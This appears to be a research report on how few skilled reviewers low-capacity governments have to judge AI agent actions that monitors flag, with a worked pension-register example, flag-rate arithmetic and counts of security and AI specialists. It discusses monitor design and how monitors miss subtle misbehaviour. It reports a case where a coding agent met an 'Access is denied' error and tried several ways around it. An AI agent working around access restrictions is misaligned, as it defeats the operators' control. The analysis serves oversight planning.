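# The shortage of skilled people to review flagged AI agent actions in low-capacity states

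## How people review the actions of AI agents, and what makes a state low-capacity

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing records or sending payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Organisations that run AI agents often use software to monitor them and pass suspicious actions to a person, who decides whether each action was acceptable. This only works if the organisation has people with the skills to make that judgement, and some governments have very few of them.

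Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The agent plans, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. A benefits office that connects an agent to its register therefore delegates a long series of small actions, most of which nobody at the office specified in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this limits both of the usual safeguards. Testers cannot list every sequence of actions beforehand, and people who check only the finished output miss errors made along the way, so someone has to review the actions themselves.

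Reviewers look for misbehaviour, which here means an action that the agent's operator did not authorise and would stop if it understood what the agent was doing. The cause can be a misread instruction, a software fault, text planted by an outsider or something the model learned in training. Knowing the cause helps a good deal in fixing the agent, but much less in deciding whether to approve a flagged action such as a payment.

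### From the action to the verdict

A hypothetical ministry of social affairs pays pensions and benefits, and its AI agents take 20,000 actions a day. An agent that tidies the pension register proposes a command to merge 312 pairs of records that look like duplicates. For each pair, the command would keep the newer record, including its bank account, and drop the older one.

The proposal goes first to a monitor, which is software, usually another AI model, that scores each action for suspiciousness. Bulk changes to bank details score high. The score passes the threshold the ministry has set, so the action is flagged and sent to a reviewer, a person with the skill and authority to judge it. The reviewer can clear the merge, stop it, or escalate it to someone more senior or more specialised. Most of the day's other actions score below the threshold and never reach a person. How many do reach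 one depends on the agents, the monitor and the threshold.

The companies that build the most advanced AI models run much the same process on their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that read transcripts of the agents' work and people who examine what the monitors flag, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, so people may examine far fewer transcripts than the monitors flag. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the share of test attacks that reaches a human reviewer, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. A shortage of reviewers in a ministry has the same effect as these filters, because some flagged actions are never examined.

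*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms have converged on agents that can pause before a consequential action, show a person structured information about it, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks outright. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that a rule fixed in advance can trigger the pause, as can the software that coordinates the agents when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs.

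### Before the action or after it

If the reviewer sees the merge before it runs and stops it, no pensioner is affected. If the review happens the next morning, the merge has already run and the overnight payments have gone out. The reviewer can still restore the register from a backup, hold the next payment run, try to recover money from the wrong accounts, and find out why the agent proposed the merge to prevent it from doing so again. But the reviewer cannot undo the payments already sent, and every further day of delay adds to them.

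How much a late review helps depends heavily on what the agent did. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transfers, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a sealed-off test environment as reversible. It recommends monitoring irreversible and high-stakes actions in real time, with software that halts the agent or calls in a person. The AI companies GovAI describes review actions only after the agents have carried them out, so GovAI also asks them to report how long it takes to detect a harmful action after it happens.

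Government auditors faced a similar choice between review before and after the fact, and more or less settled it decades ago. *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a statement of auditing principles from INTOSAI, the international body for national audit offices, grants that audit before the fact can prevent damage, but objects that it creates too much work and blurs who is responsible. Audit after the fact makes responsibility clear, may lead to compensation and may stop the same breach from recurring. INTOSAI calls audit after the fact indispensable for every audit office and leaves audit before the fact to each country's circumstances. The objection about workload is stronger for software that acts thousands of times a day. The objection about responsibility also applies, because once a reviewer has approved an agent's code change, it is no longer obvious who is responsible for a mistake in it.

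In practice organisations mix the two. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, sets out four levels of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action. In between, the agent needs approval at significant steps, or at critical ones only. At the other end it runs without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. The framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

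| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | The agent proposes a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it first |
| 10% | Security changes | The agent does not touch these |

These requests come from one company, and a ministry whose main work is moving money might find far fewer of its actions in the top row. Actions in the top row still need a designated reviewer, and those in the middle row need a qualified engineer. Sorting actions this way saves a lot of skilled time, but someone still has to supply the skilled time that remains necessary.

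IMDA also suggests that the system should refuse an action if the agent cannot reach a human supervisor. That seems clearly right for an hour's outage. But in a ministry where the supervisor's post has been vacant for months, the same rule would stop updates to the pension register, and the ministry would probably soon abandon the rule.

### What the reviewer must know and be able to do

The merge looks sensible because duplicate records are a real problem and clearing them up is the agent's job. To judge it properly, a reviewer needs to understand how the agent works well enough to find its instructions in the log, check what it read just before proposing the command, and decide how much to trust its explanation. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions.

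The reviewer also has to know how the computer system works, such as whether a merge archives the dropped record or overwrites it, and when the payment software will next read bank details from the register.

In this ministry, a widow who draws both her own old-age pension and a survivor's pension correctly has two records under the same name and identity number. Forty of the 312 pairs belong to such widows, and each of them will lose a pension if the merge goes through.

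A good database engineer who had never worked in pensions would probably clear the command. A pensions clerk with thirty years' experience knows about the widows, but may not be able to read the command well enough to see that it affects them. The ministry needs one person with both kinds of knowledge, or two people with time to talk to each other. IMDA asks for reviewers with expertise in the relevant field, and warns about people who have an agent write software that they lack the engineering skill to check.

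Software can do some of this work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing the claims that a reviewer must establish before accepting an action, attaching a test to each claim where one exists, and marking those that still need expert judgment. A script could confirm that the register archives dropped records. It is harder to automate the decision about whether two records describe one pension or two, at least until somebody who knows about the widows has written the rule. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, and worse in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to check it. Much of ministries' work is more like law than software engineering.

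A reviewer who sees that the merge is wrong also needs the power to stop the command or, if it has already run, to cut off the agent's access to the register, order a rollback and hold the payment run. Holding the payment run could make every pensioner in the country wait, possibly over a false alarm, and few administrations let a junior analyst do it. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Agent Liability EU, a guide to the Act, oversight is not effective if the procedure goes through three levels of management before anyone can halt the system. Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Few low-capacity states fall under the Act anyway,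 but its requirement is still a good description of the reviewer's job.

Authority also has to belong to a specific person, or flags go up the hierarchy and stay there unresolved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict when an organisation cannot name the person who owns the decision.

### Low-capacity states

A low-capacity state is one whose administration lacks the staff, money or organisation to carry out much of what it decides. For instance, it may pass a sound data protection law but have nobody to enforce it.

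The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator comes fairly close to measuring state capacity. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that it captures perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and carried out, and the credibility of the government's decisions. These perceptions come from surveys of households and firms and from expert assessments. A statistical model combines the sources, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The resulting estimates mostly fall between -2.5 and 2.5. Since a revision in 2025, the Bank has also reported them on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents a hypothetical country with the worst possible rating on every globally representative source and 100 represents one with the best. The world average on this scale is in the low to mid 50s, based on data through 2024.

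That scale has no cutoff for "low". The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, compares each country with the median of its income group, according to MCC's *Government Effectiveness Indicator*. This is reasonable for comparing poor countries with one another, but about half of any group falls below its median however well or badly the group is run. The absolute scale is more useful here, provided that the reader takes the margins of error seriously. The World Bank gives a 90 percent interval for every score, and a cautious rule would call a state low-capacity only if its whole interval lies below the world average. The width of the interval depends partly on how many sources cover a country. A score from one source has a margin about twice as wide as a score from five, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

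A bigger difficulty is that the score combines the quality of the bureaucracy with the state of seaports, trains, roads, primary schools and electricity supply. Terrible roads can lower a country's score, and good roads can raise it, whether or not the country employs a decent computer security team. The World Bank warns that the indicators are often too coarse to guide specific reforms. A low score is a reason to suspect a shortage of reviewers, but confirming one requires counting the specialists.

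A single national score also hides a lot of variation within the state. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* ranks countries separately in four areas. Excluding Mauritius, Rwanda leads Sub-Saharan Africa in public policy, Kenya and Zambia lead in national delivery, and Uganda leads in people and processes. BusinessWorld reports that the Chandler Good Government Index, which scores governments from 0 to 1 on seven pillars, gives the Philippines 0.64 for financial stewardship and 0.51 for strong institutions. These are broad areas, and the gaps between individual agencies could well be wider. A central bank that sets its own salaries may have security engineers on staff while the social ministry shares one contractor with two other departments. For the pension register, the skills that matter are those of the staff at the agency that runs the agent.

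An agency's review budget is the number of flagged actions that its reviewers can examine properly in a given period. Safety evaluations of AI agents usually assume a fixed review budget, and Turan (2026) writes in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that the field implicitly treats the reviewer as always available and always reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates a deployed agent's reliability from the work it completes unreviewed and the work that goes to people, and allows the people's success rate to be either measured or assumed. An assumed success rate could be badly wrong in a ministry where nobody on duty would have noticed the widows. The catch rate is the share of all misbehaviour that the monitor flags and a reviewer then examines and recognises, so it depends on whether the assumed reviewers exist.

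## Where low-capacity governments use AI agents, and how many actions get flagged

A government needs reviewers only if it runs agents whose actions somebody may have to stop. As of late 2026, there is little public evidence that governments in low- and lower-middle-income countries run such agents. They have launched chatbots, used prediction models and signed agreements with AI companies. Of the prominent projects below, only one clearly involves an agent that a government already has, a programming tool in Rwanda.

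| Project | Stage | Acts or answers | Who runs it | Who reviews its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code for Rwanda's government developers | Agreement in February 2026, training under way by March | Acts: edits and runs code | Developer teams in government institutions | Nobody named |
| Payment agents at Kenya's central bank | Under consideration | Would act | The central bank | Human oversight promised, nobody named |
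| Kenyan tax chatbot on WhatsApp | Rollout in January 2026 | Answers, and lets taxpayers file returns | Kenya Revenue Authority | Taxpayers start each filing themselves |
| GovGuide Nigeria | Unveiled in May 2026 | Answers | Publica AI built it with the federal government and Meta | No actions to review |
| Ondo AI, Nigeria | Launched in September 2026 | Unclear | Ondo State | Unclear |
| AI for social welfare in Zimbabwe | A minister's proposal | Nothing running yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

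### Announcements and working systems

Rwanda's agreement is a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, developer teams across government institutions will use Claude and Claude Code, and will get training and credits for the models. Claude Code is an agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government*, wrote in March that government developers were already training on it.

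Neither Anthropic's announcement nor *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, names anyone to review what the agents do. Presumably the developer using the agent does it. That may work while one person watches one agent, but less well once the agent runs for hours on its own. Sofi's complaint is that no parliament, international body or civil-society group had to examine the deal before the two sides signed it. Such a body could ask good questions about prices and data, but it would not read the agents' command logs day to day.

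Rwanda has a new agency that could employ reviewers. Its cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, and in October President Paul Kagame appointed senior officials to lead its operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency is meant to coordinate the development and adoption of AI. If it succeeds, there will be more agent actions to check, whether or not it hires reviewers.

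Rwanda's Irembo platform offers more than 100 government services and has cut processing times by 80 percent. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Chimboza and Waita, 2025) points out that it did this without AI. Software of this kind follows rules that a programmer wrote, so there are no agent actions to review. But Irembo covers identity, land and civil registration, so an agent connected to it could change many important records.

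In Kenya, the gap between claims about AI and working systems is wider. In *Kenya’s Human-Centred AI Government Service Delivery*, Yusuf describes a new model of government emerging across ministries and counties, in which AI systems "analyse, decide, execute". The examples are things AI can do, such as simulating budgets or advising farmers, and none is a named agent in use.

The central bank is more cautious. Its director of research, Robert Mudida, said in November that the bank saw opportunities for agents in areas like payments but was "going slowly", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The bank promises to keep human oversight of decisions made with the technology. It is exploring more than 300 AI applications, testing a chatbot, and already using AI to forecast and to fill gaps in economic data. Its caution about payments seems sensible because they are hard to undo.

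Kenya's tax authority has systems closer to daily use. Its WhatsApp chatbot offers 15 services and lets people ask questions and file returns, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (January 2026). Filing a return this way changes a government record, but only at the taxpayer's request. The authority also uses AI-powered risk engines in tax compliance, according to Kenya Revenue Authority's *President Ruto Hails KRA’s AI-Led Reforms, Honours Taxpayers for Upholding Compliance*. A risk engine normally scores cases so that officials know where to look, which makes it more like a monitor than an agent. It can add to the cases waiting for a skilled person.

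Kenya also signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York on 22 September. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) describes an umbrella framework from which ministries and agencies can develop their own programmes. The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide coordination, and Kenyan law will govern any use of government data. The areas of cooperation include AI safety and evaluation, so a later programme could include training for reviewers. *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (Diarra, 2026) reports that neither this declaration nor a second cooperation paper from the same week comes with funding. Without a budget, the framework cannot yet pay reviewers' salaries.

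Nigeria's federal government has a working assistant but not an agent. GovGuide Nigeria answers by voice and text in several languages and helps people find government services, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). A wrong answer can make somebody spend a day travelling to the wrong office, which is a reason to test the answers, but the assistant issues no commands for a reviewer to stop.

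Ondo State's system is the closest in subject to the hypothetical ministry's pension register. *Ondo deploys AI system to manage civil servants' payroll, pension, personnel records* (Abdulrasheed, 2026) reports that Governor Lucky Aiyedatiwa launched it in September. "Manage" could mean that the software only looks up records for a clerk, who remains responsible for every change. It could also mean that the software edits bank details or pension entitlements by itself, in which case the state needs people who can judge those edits.

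Zimbabwe's minister for public service and social welfare, Edgar Moyo, has so far only suggested uses for AI. At a United Nations summit in Baku in November, he said it could analyse verified beneficiary records, improve case management and anticipate demand for assistance, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The analyses and forecasts would give officials information to read, whereas an agent used for case management might begin to open, close and amend files.

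Togo has gone further than most countries in using AI for welfare, but it did so without agents. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its Novissi programme used machine learning on mobile phone and satellite data to find poor households, and between December 2020 and April 2021 it paid about $20 a month to 154,238 people selected this way. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *African governments become customers for local AI* (2026) reports that this targeting was 42 percent more accurate than choosing the poorest districts. Officials can check such a model before a payment round by testing it against survey data and looking at who was left out, while an agent that amends records all day needs continuous checking.

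The same article mentions 21 AI applications that six African countries have identified, at stages from early planning to deployment, and a Rwandan list of 42 potential uses. Even if many of these become agents, most of the demand for review in such countries is still to come.

Public announcements probably understate present use somewhat, because a contractor who maintains a ministry's database or an employee with a personal subscription can start using a coding agent without any announcement. But Rwanda and Kenya are among the better-run administrations in their region, by the Blavatnik rankings, so their experience may be a poor guide to weaker states.

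Once a government adopts agents, the number of actions can rise quickly. For example, if 100 government programmers each used a coding agent that ran 200 commands a day, the agents would take 20,000 actions a day, the same number as in the hypothetical ministry.

### How many actions the monitor flags

The number of flags depends on how many actions the agents take and on three rates. The base rate is the share of all actions that are misbehaviour. The hit rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Together they give:

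flags = actions × (base rate × hit rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that in the hypothetical ministry 1 action in 10,000 is misbehaviour, and that the monitor flags 80 percent of misbehaviour and 1 percent of harmless actions. These rates are invented. Of the day's 20,000 actions, 2 are misbehaviour on average, and the monitor flags 1.6 of them. It also flags about 200 of the 19,998 harmless actions. The reviewers therefore get about 202 flags a day, and have to clear about 125 harmless actions for every one that is misbehaviour.

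Harmless actions outnumber bad ones here by 9,999 to 1, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The table shows the results for the same ministry at other false-alarm rates, with the hit rate held at 80 percent.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True flags a day | Flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.6 | 626 |
| 1% | 200 | 1.6 | 126 |
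| 0.1% | 20 | 1.6 | 13.5 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.25 |

A ministry needs a better monitor to move down the table. It can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold on its existing monitor, but it will normally lose some true flags.

How often the agents misbehave hardly affects the workload. If a software update made them misbehave twice as often, the daily total would go from about 201.6 flags to 203.2. Chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about 14 in either direction on a typical day, and by more if the agents tend to repeat similar actions, so nobody watching the total would notice the change.

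The ministry can estimate how many flags it will get without knowing how often its agents misbehave. It can run the monitor for a few weeks, count the flags, and staff accordingly. Even if the agents never misbehaved, the monitor would raise about 200 flags a day.

The number of flags also depends on what the ministry treats as one action. The merge of 312 pairs of pension records was a single command, so it could raise only one flag. If the agent had merged the pairs one at a time, the same mistake could have raised up to 312 flags. A monitor that scores whole working sessions would raise one flag either way, and the reviewer would have to read the whole session. Totals from two organisations are therefore hard to compare unless both count the same thing.

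### Why OpenAI has so few flags

OpenAI published figures in March 2026 on its monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

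OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 7 a day. If "tens of millions" of sessions means only 20 million, that is one alert for every 20,000 sessions. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false alarms, the false-alarm rate at that severity was no higher than 0.005 percent of sessions. A rate of 1 percent would have produced about 200,000 false alarms over the same period, or more than 1,300 a day.

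Much of the difference probably comes from what the monitor can read. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong model of its own, and gave it the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output. A bulk change to bank details looks alarming on its own, but much less so if the monitor can also see the head of payroll's instruction to make it. Context can also raise suspicion. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. That pattern is much easier to see across a session than in any single step.

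The number of alerts also depends on the severity threshold. The 1,000 alerts are those of moderate severity and don't include any milder ones. A ministry that wants to know about every doubtful change to a pension would set its threshold lower than a company looking for serious breaches.

OpenAI can also reduce the number of flags by changing the agents. After the access-denied case, it rewrote their instructions because the original wording had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Making such a correction requires someone who can trace an incident to a sentence in the instructions, and that person would be equally useful as a reviewer.

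A ministry could buy part of this by renting a strong model as its monitor and having it read whole sessions, if it can pay to process every session twice. It may not get to see the full reasoning of an agent rented from a foreign company. It would also need somebody to tune the monitor to pension work, where the suspicious patterns differ from those in software development. The 1 percent in the worked example is plausible for a ministry that has done little of this, and a well-equipped one might do far better.

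### What a low number of flags leaves open

The number of flags includes misbehaviour that the monitor detected and harmless actions that it flagged by mistake, but not misbehaviour that it missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts were real. If the monitor caught 80 percent of real cases, there were 375 of them and it missed 75. If it caught only 10 percent, there were 3,000 and it missed 2,700. OpenAI would have seen the same 1,000 alerts in both cases.

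If the hypothetical ministry had OpenAI's rate of alerts, and its 20,000 daily actions came in 1,000 sessions of 20 actions each, it would get about one alert every 20 days. Its agents would misbehave 40 times in that period. If each case fell in a separate session, the monitor would miss at least 39 of them. We can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether OpenAI's monitor is missing misbehavior in this way, or whether OpenAI's agents misbehave less often than the ministry's are assumed to, or mostly in ways too minor for a moderate alert.

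OpenAI does have some better evidence. Its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and it found further incidents that nobody had reported. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. At the 95 percent confidence level, the monitor could still be missing up to about a quarter of such cases if there were 10 reports, or about 3 percent if there were 100.

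Even a large number of reports would overrepresent blatant misbehaviour, because employees report what they notice. Monitors also detect blatant misbehaviour more easily. Both would miss a subtle error in a file that nobody opened, so a monitor's perfect score on the reported cases is little evidence that it catches such errors.

The monitor also had a perfect score on another test, in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. OpenAI notes that this test is in several ways easier for the monitor than real deployments, and that the company cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in open-ended real use.

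Examining a random sample of actions, flagged or not, is a poor remedy when misbehaviour is rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A sample of 100 with the same proportion of defects contains only 2, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The paper suggests instead sampling 40 items each from the routine, borderline and defective groups, then reweighting the results to match the real proportions.

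Misbehaviour by the ministry's agents is 200 times rarer than that, so a random sample of 100 actions would usually contain none. To find 40 real cases by random sampling, reviewers would have to examine about 400,000 actions, which is everything the agents do in 20 days. They would have to examine even more if they looked only at actions the monitor let through, because just 1 in about 50,000 of those is misbehaviour. A ministry that struggles to examine 200 actions a day could not review that many, so it would have to test the monitor with cases made up by somebody who knows about widows with two pensions.

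Without such tests, a ministry short of reviewers can improve its figures by raising the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the hit rate from 80 percent to 40 percent. The daily total falls from about 202 flags to 21, but the number of misbehaviour cases the monitor misses rises from 0.4 a day to 1.2. This may be a good trade if reviewers would never have got to most of the 202 flags. But while staff can see that the queue is shorter, they learn of the extra missed cases only when someone affected complains, such as a pensioner whose money is missing.

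## How many machine-learning and security specialists these states have, and how many leave

The hypothetical ministry's monitor raises about 202 flags a day, and the ministry has to find people who can judge them. The obvious candidates are computer security specialists, who already investigate suspicious network activity, and machine-learning specialists, who know how AI models go wrong. Employer surveys, professional registers, certificate counts and job advertisements give a rough idea of how many such people a country has. There is much less evidence on how many people have both sets of skills and work for the state.

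### What employers report

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 Regional Analysis* (2026), 63 percent of organisations in Sub-Saharan Africa and 65 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean report that they lack the critical people and skills to meet their current security objectives, compared with 43 percent in Europe and Central Asia.

| Region | Lack critical security skills | Have no process for checking AI tools | Check AI tools periodically |
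|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 65% | 51% | 19% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 63% | 45% | 29% |
| North America | 48% | 18% | 56% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 47% | 24% | 56% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 44% | 19% | 48% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 43% | 26% | 36% |
| South Asia | 43% | 26% | 40% |

Each organisation answered the question about skills by comparing its staff with its own objectives, so the answers don't show how many specialists it has. A ministry that has never tried to monitor its own systems could truthfully answer that it has enough staff. South Asia does as well as Europe on this question and North America does slightly worse than both, probably more because their ambitions differ than because their numbers of specialists do.

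The question about AI tools is less open to interpretation, and the gap between regions is wider. An organisation with no process for checking a tool before use is unlikely to have people ready to check what the tool does afterwards, although some may have such people and not use them.

The survey covers other organisations as well as governments. The World Economic Forum says several outside bodies contributed to it, including ISC2, which certifies security professionals, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. If these bodies passed the questionnaire on to their members, it probably reached organisations more interested in security than a typical social ministry.

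Estimates of the total shortage also depend on how many specialists employers want. In an article about the World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2026*, Camara (2026, *Afrique subsaharienne*) puts Sub-Saharan Africa's deficit at 100,000 security experts. The head of Ghana's Cyber Security Authority has put the worldwide shortage at 4.8 million, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana’s cybersecurity skills gap widening*. On these figures, Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 2 percent of the worldwide shortage, though it has about 15 percent of the world's people. The share may be low because the two estimates come from different methods. It would also be low if the estimates count only posts that employers want to fill, since an employer that never created a security post has no vacancy to report.

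Creating the posts does not guarantee qualified applicants either. In a 2024 survey by the CSIR, a South African research council, 63 percent of security positions were partly or fully unfilled (cited in Tredger, 2026, *SA grapples with growing demand for AI and cyber security skills*). Only 4 percent of applicants had at least three quarters of the required qualifications, and more than a third had less than a quarter. Some of the job descriptions probably asked for too much, but South Africa is richer than most of its neighbours, and a poorer state offering a less attractive salary would hardly do better.

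### Counting security specialists

Ghana comes closer to a count, because its security professionals must register with a national authority and obtain accreditation. The authority had registered 1,451 of them by September 2024, with more applications in progress, according to Graphic Online's *Cyber Security Authority licenses service providers, others*. That is about one for every 24,000 Ghanaians.

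Far fewer had completed the process. Techpoint Africa's *51 cybersecurity players get licences in Ghana* reports 35 accredited professionals in the first round. The Cyber Security Authority's *SECOND BATCH OF CYBERSECURITY PLAYERS LICENCED* (2024) reports another 69, and Dankwah's *CSA presents certificates, accreditation to cybersecurity service providers, professionals* reports 58 more, for a total of 162 by the end of November 2024. The total has presumably grown. The Cyber Security Authority (2026) now advises institutions to engage only people it has accredited, and has promised to publish the full list.

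The number of Ghanaians who can do security work is probably closer to 1,451 than to 162, since paperwork takes time and competent people may put it off. But a ministry that follows the authority's advice can choose only accredited people.

Elsewhere, the number of people with international certificates gives a cruder measure of the security workforce. The undated *Certification Assessment* series from CREST, a body that accredits security-testing companies, lists 192 holders of ISC2 security certificates in Nigeria, 63 in Kenya, 12 in Ethiopia and 10 in Tanzania.

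| Country | People | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1,451 | Security professionals registered by September 2024 |
| Ghana | 162 | Security professionals accredited by November 2024 |
| Nigeria | 192 | Holders of ISC2 certificates, undated |
| Kenya | 63 | Holders of ISC2 certificates, undated |
| Ethiopia | 12 | Holders of ISC2 certificates, undated |
| Tanzania | 10 | Holders of ISC2 certificates, undated |

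The counts in this table are better evidence that international credentials are rare than that skill is rare. The United States had about 95,000 holders of ISC2's best-known certificate in 2022. The table's figure of 12 for Ethiopia, a country of well over 100 million people, does not measure how many competent security specialists it has. The certificates cost money, and people get them mainly where employers ask for them. According to CREST's country assessments, employers in Kenya wanted the best-known one "moderately", while job advertisements in Ethiopia and Tanzania seldom mentioned it. The counts may also be several years old.

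### Counting people who can evaluate AI

For its report *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026), the GSMA, a trade association of mobile network operators, had a consultancy map African AI talent in seven clusters of skills. Experts rated the availability of each cluster from 1 (scarce) to 5 (widely available). The lowest rating, 1.9, was for evaluation and quality assurance, the cluster closest to a reviewer's work, which includes testing models, detecting bias and analysing errors.

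GSMA ranks the gaps by multiplying a cluster's importance by 6 minus its availability. The experts rated evaluation's importance at 3.2, and its availability was 1.9, so it scores 3.2 × (6 − 1.9), or about 13.1 out of a possible 25. Evaluation was the only one of the seven clusters to reach GSMA's "high priority" band for the continent as a whole.

These ratings come from 11 experts, although the researchers contacted 333 organisations. Judging by the list of contributors, Southern Africa and Central Africa had one respondent each. The Southern African respondent rated the availability of evaluation skills at 5, the maximum, while the Central African respondent rated it at 1, the minimum. The regional scores are also hard to reconcile with the overall average of 1.9, because West Africa's score would have to be negative if the five regions counted equally.

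GSMA found that evaluation skills appear in 14.16 percent of 9,937 African AI job advertisements, but in only 3.37 percent of 25,489 research papers and 0.63 percent of 27,349 collections of code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The share of job advertisements that mention evaluation is about four times the share of research papers that do.

However, a program sorted all these items by keyword, and testing is often a small part of a larger project that the program would have filed under something else. One GSMA interviewee argued that African expertise in areas such as evaluation often goes undocumented. So evaluation skills are probably scarce, but less scarce than their near-absence from GitHub suggests.

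The advertisements also show that some countries have small markets for AI specialists. About 810 of the advertisements are from Kenya, about 180 from Ethiopia, and fewer than 100 from Zimbabwe, whose minister has proposed using AI for social welfare. In markets this small, few people can build a career in AI at home, and few employers have senior staff who could train them.

### From specialists to a ministry's own staff

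A reviewer of agent actions needs some knowledge of both machine learning and security. Ghana's register lists 1,451 security professionals, and GSMA's mapping counts signs of AI skill, but neither shows how many people have both.

The indirect evidence suggests the number is nearer the low end. Ghana's security chief listed AI among the skills in particularly short supply among specialists who remain in the country, according to Graphic Online. Richer countries have this difficulty too. In the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, 54 percent of organisations worldwide cite insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security.

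Many of the people who have both skills do not work for the state. GSMA asked its 11 experts which sectors want AI talent. All 11 named startups, nine named financial services, eight named telecoms companies and five named government. Their answers indicate which sectors compete for specialists but don't measure how many each sector employs. The totals for Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania do not separate civil servants from bank employees, so the rest of the worked example relies on assumptions.

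Suppose the hypothetical ministry belongs to a country with 1,500 security specialists, about as many as Ghana had registered. If 1 in 10 of them can also follow an AI agent's log well enough to judge it, and 1 in 10 of those works for the state, the government has 15 possible reviewers, fewer than one for each of its 25 ministries and large agencies. If both shares are 1 in 4, it has 94, or nearly four each. Both shares are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A government could estimate its own number by sending its IT departments a short questionnaire.

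The pool of potential reviewers could be larger than these counts for two reasons. A reviewer does not need to know how to build a model, so an experienced database administrator could probably learn to read an agent's log in less time than it takes to train a machine-learning engineer. A ministry can also pair a security engineer with somebody who knows the AI system. But these counts do not measure how many of the specialists understand pensions.

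The hypothetical ministry does fairly well by this reckoning. It has four people who could review flags, all of whom also have other duties.

### How many leave, and for what

Skilled people emigrate at high rates from many poor and small countries. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, puts the rates at 10 to 50 percent for groups such as engineers, scientists, inventors and doctors. Of all bachelor's degree holders from low-income countries, 18 percent live in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated, as have 91 percent of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates.

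Richer countries also lose skilled people. Two thirds of software engineering graduates from top Canadian universities are abroad, according to Batista and colleagues. But Canada can recruit replacements from the rest of the world, which isn't possible for a government with little to offer an immigrant engineer.

Most of these rates measure how many people live abroad now, not how many leave each year. If 2 percent of a profession left every year for 20 years and none came back, a third of it would be abroad. At that rate, a ministry with four reviewers would lose one about every 12 years. A high national emigration rate therefore does not by itself show that a ministry will lose its reviewers quickly. The annual rate could be much higher for people whose skills foreign employers especially want.

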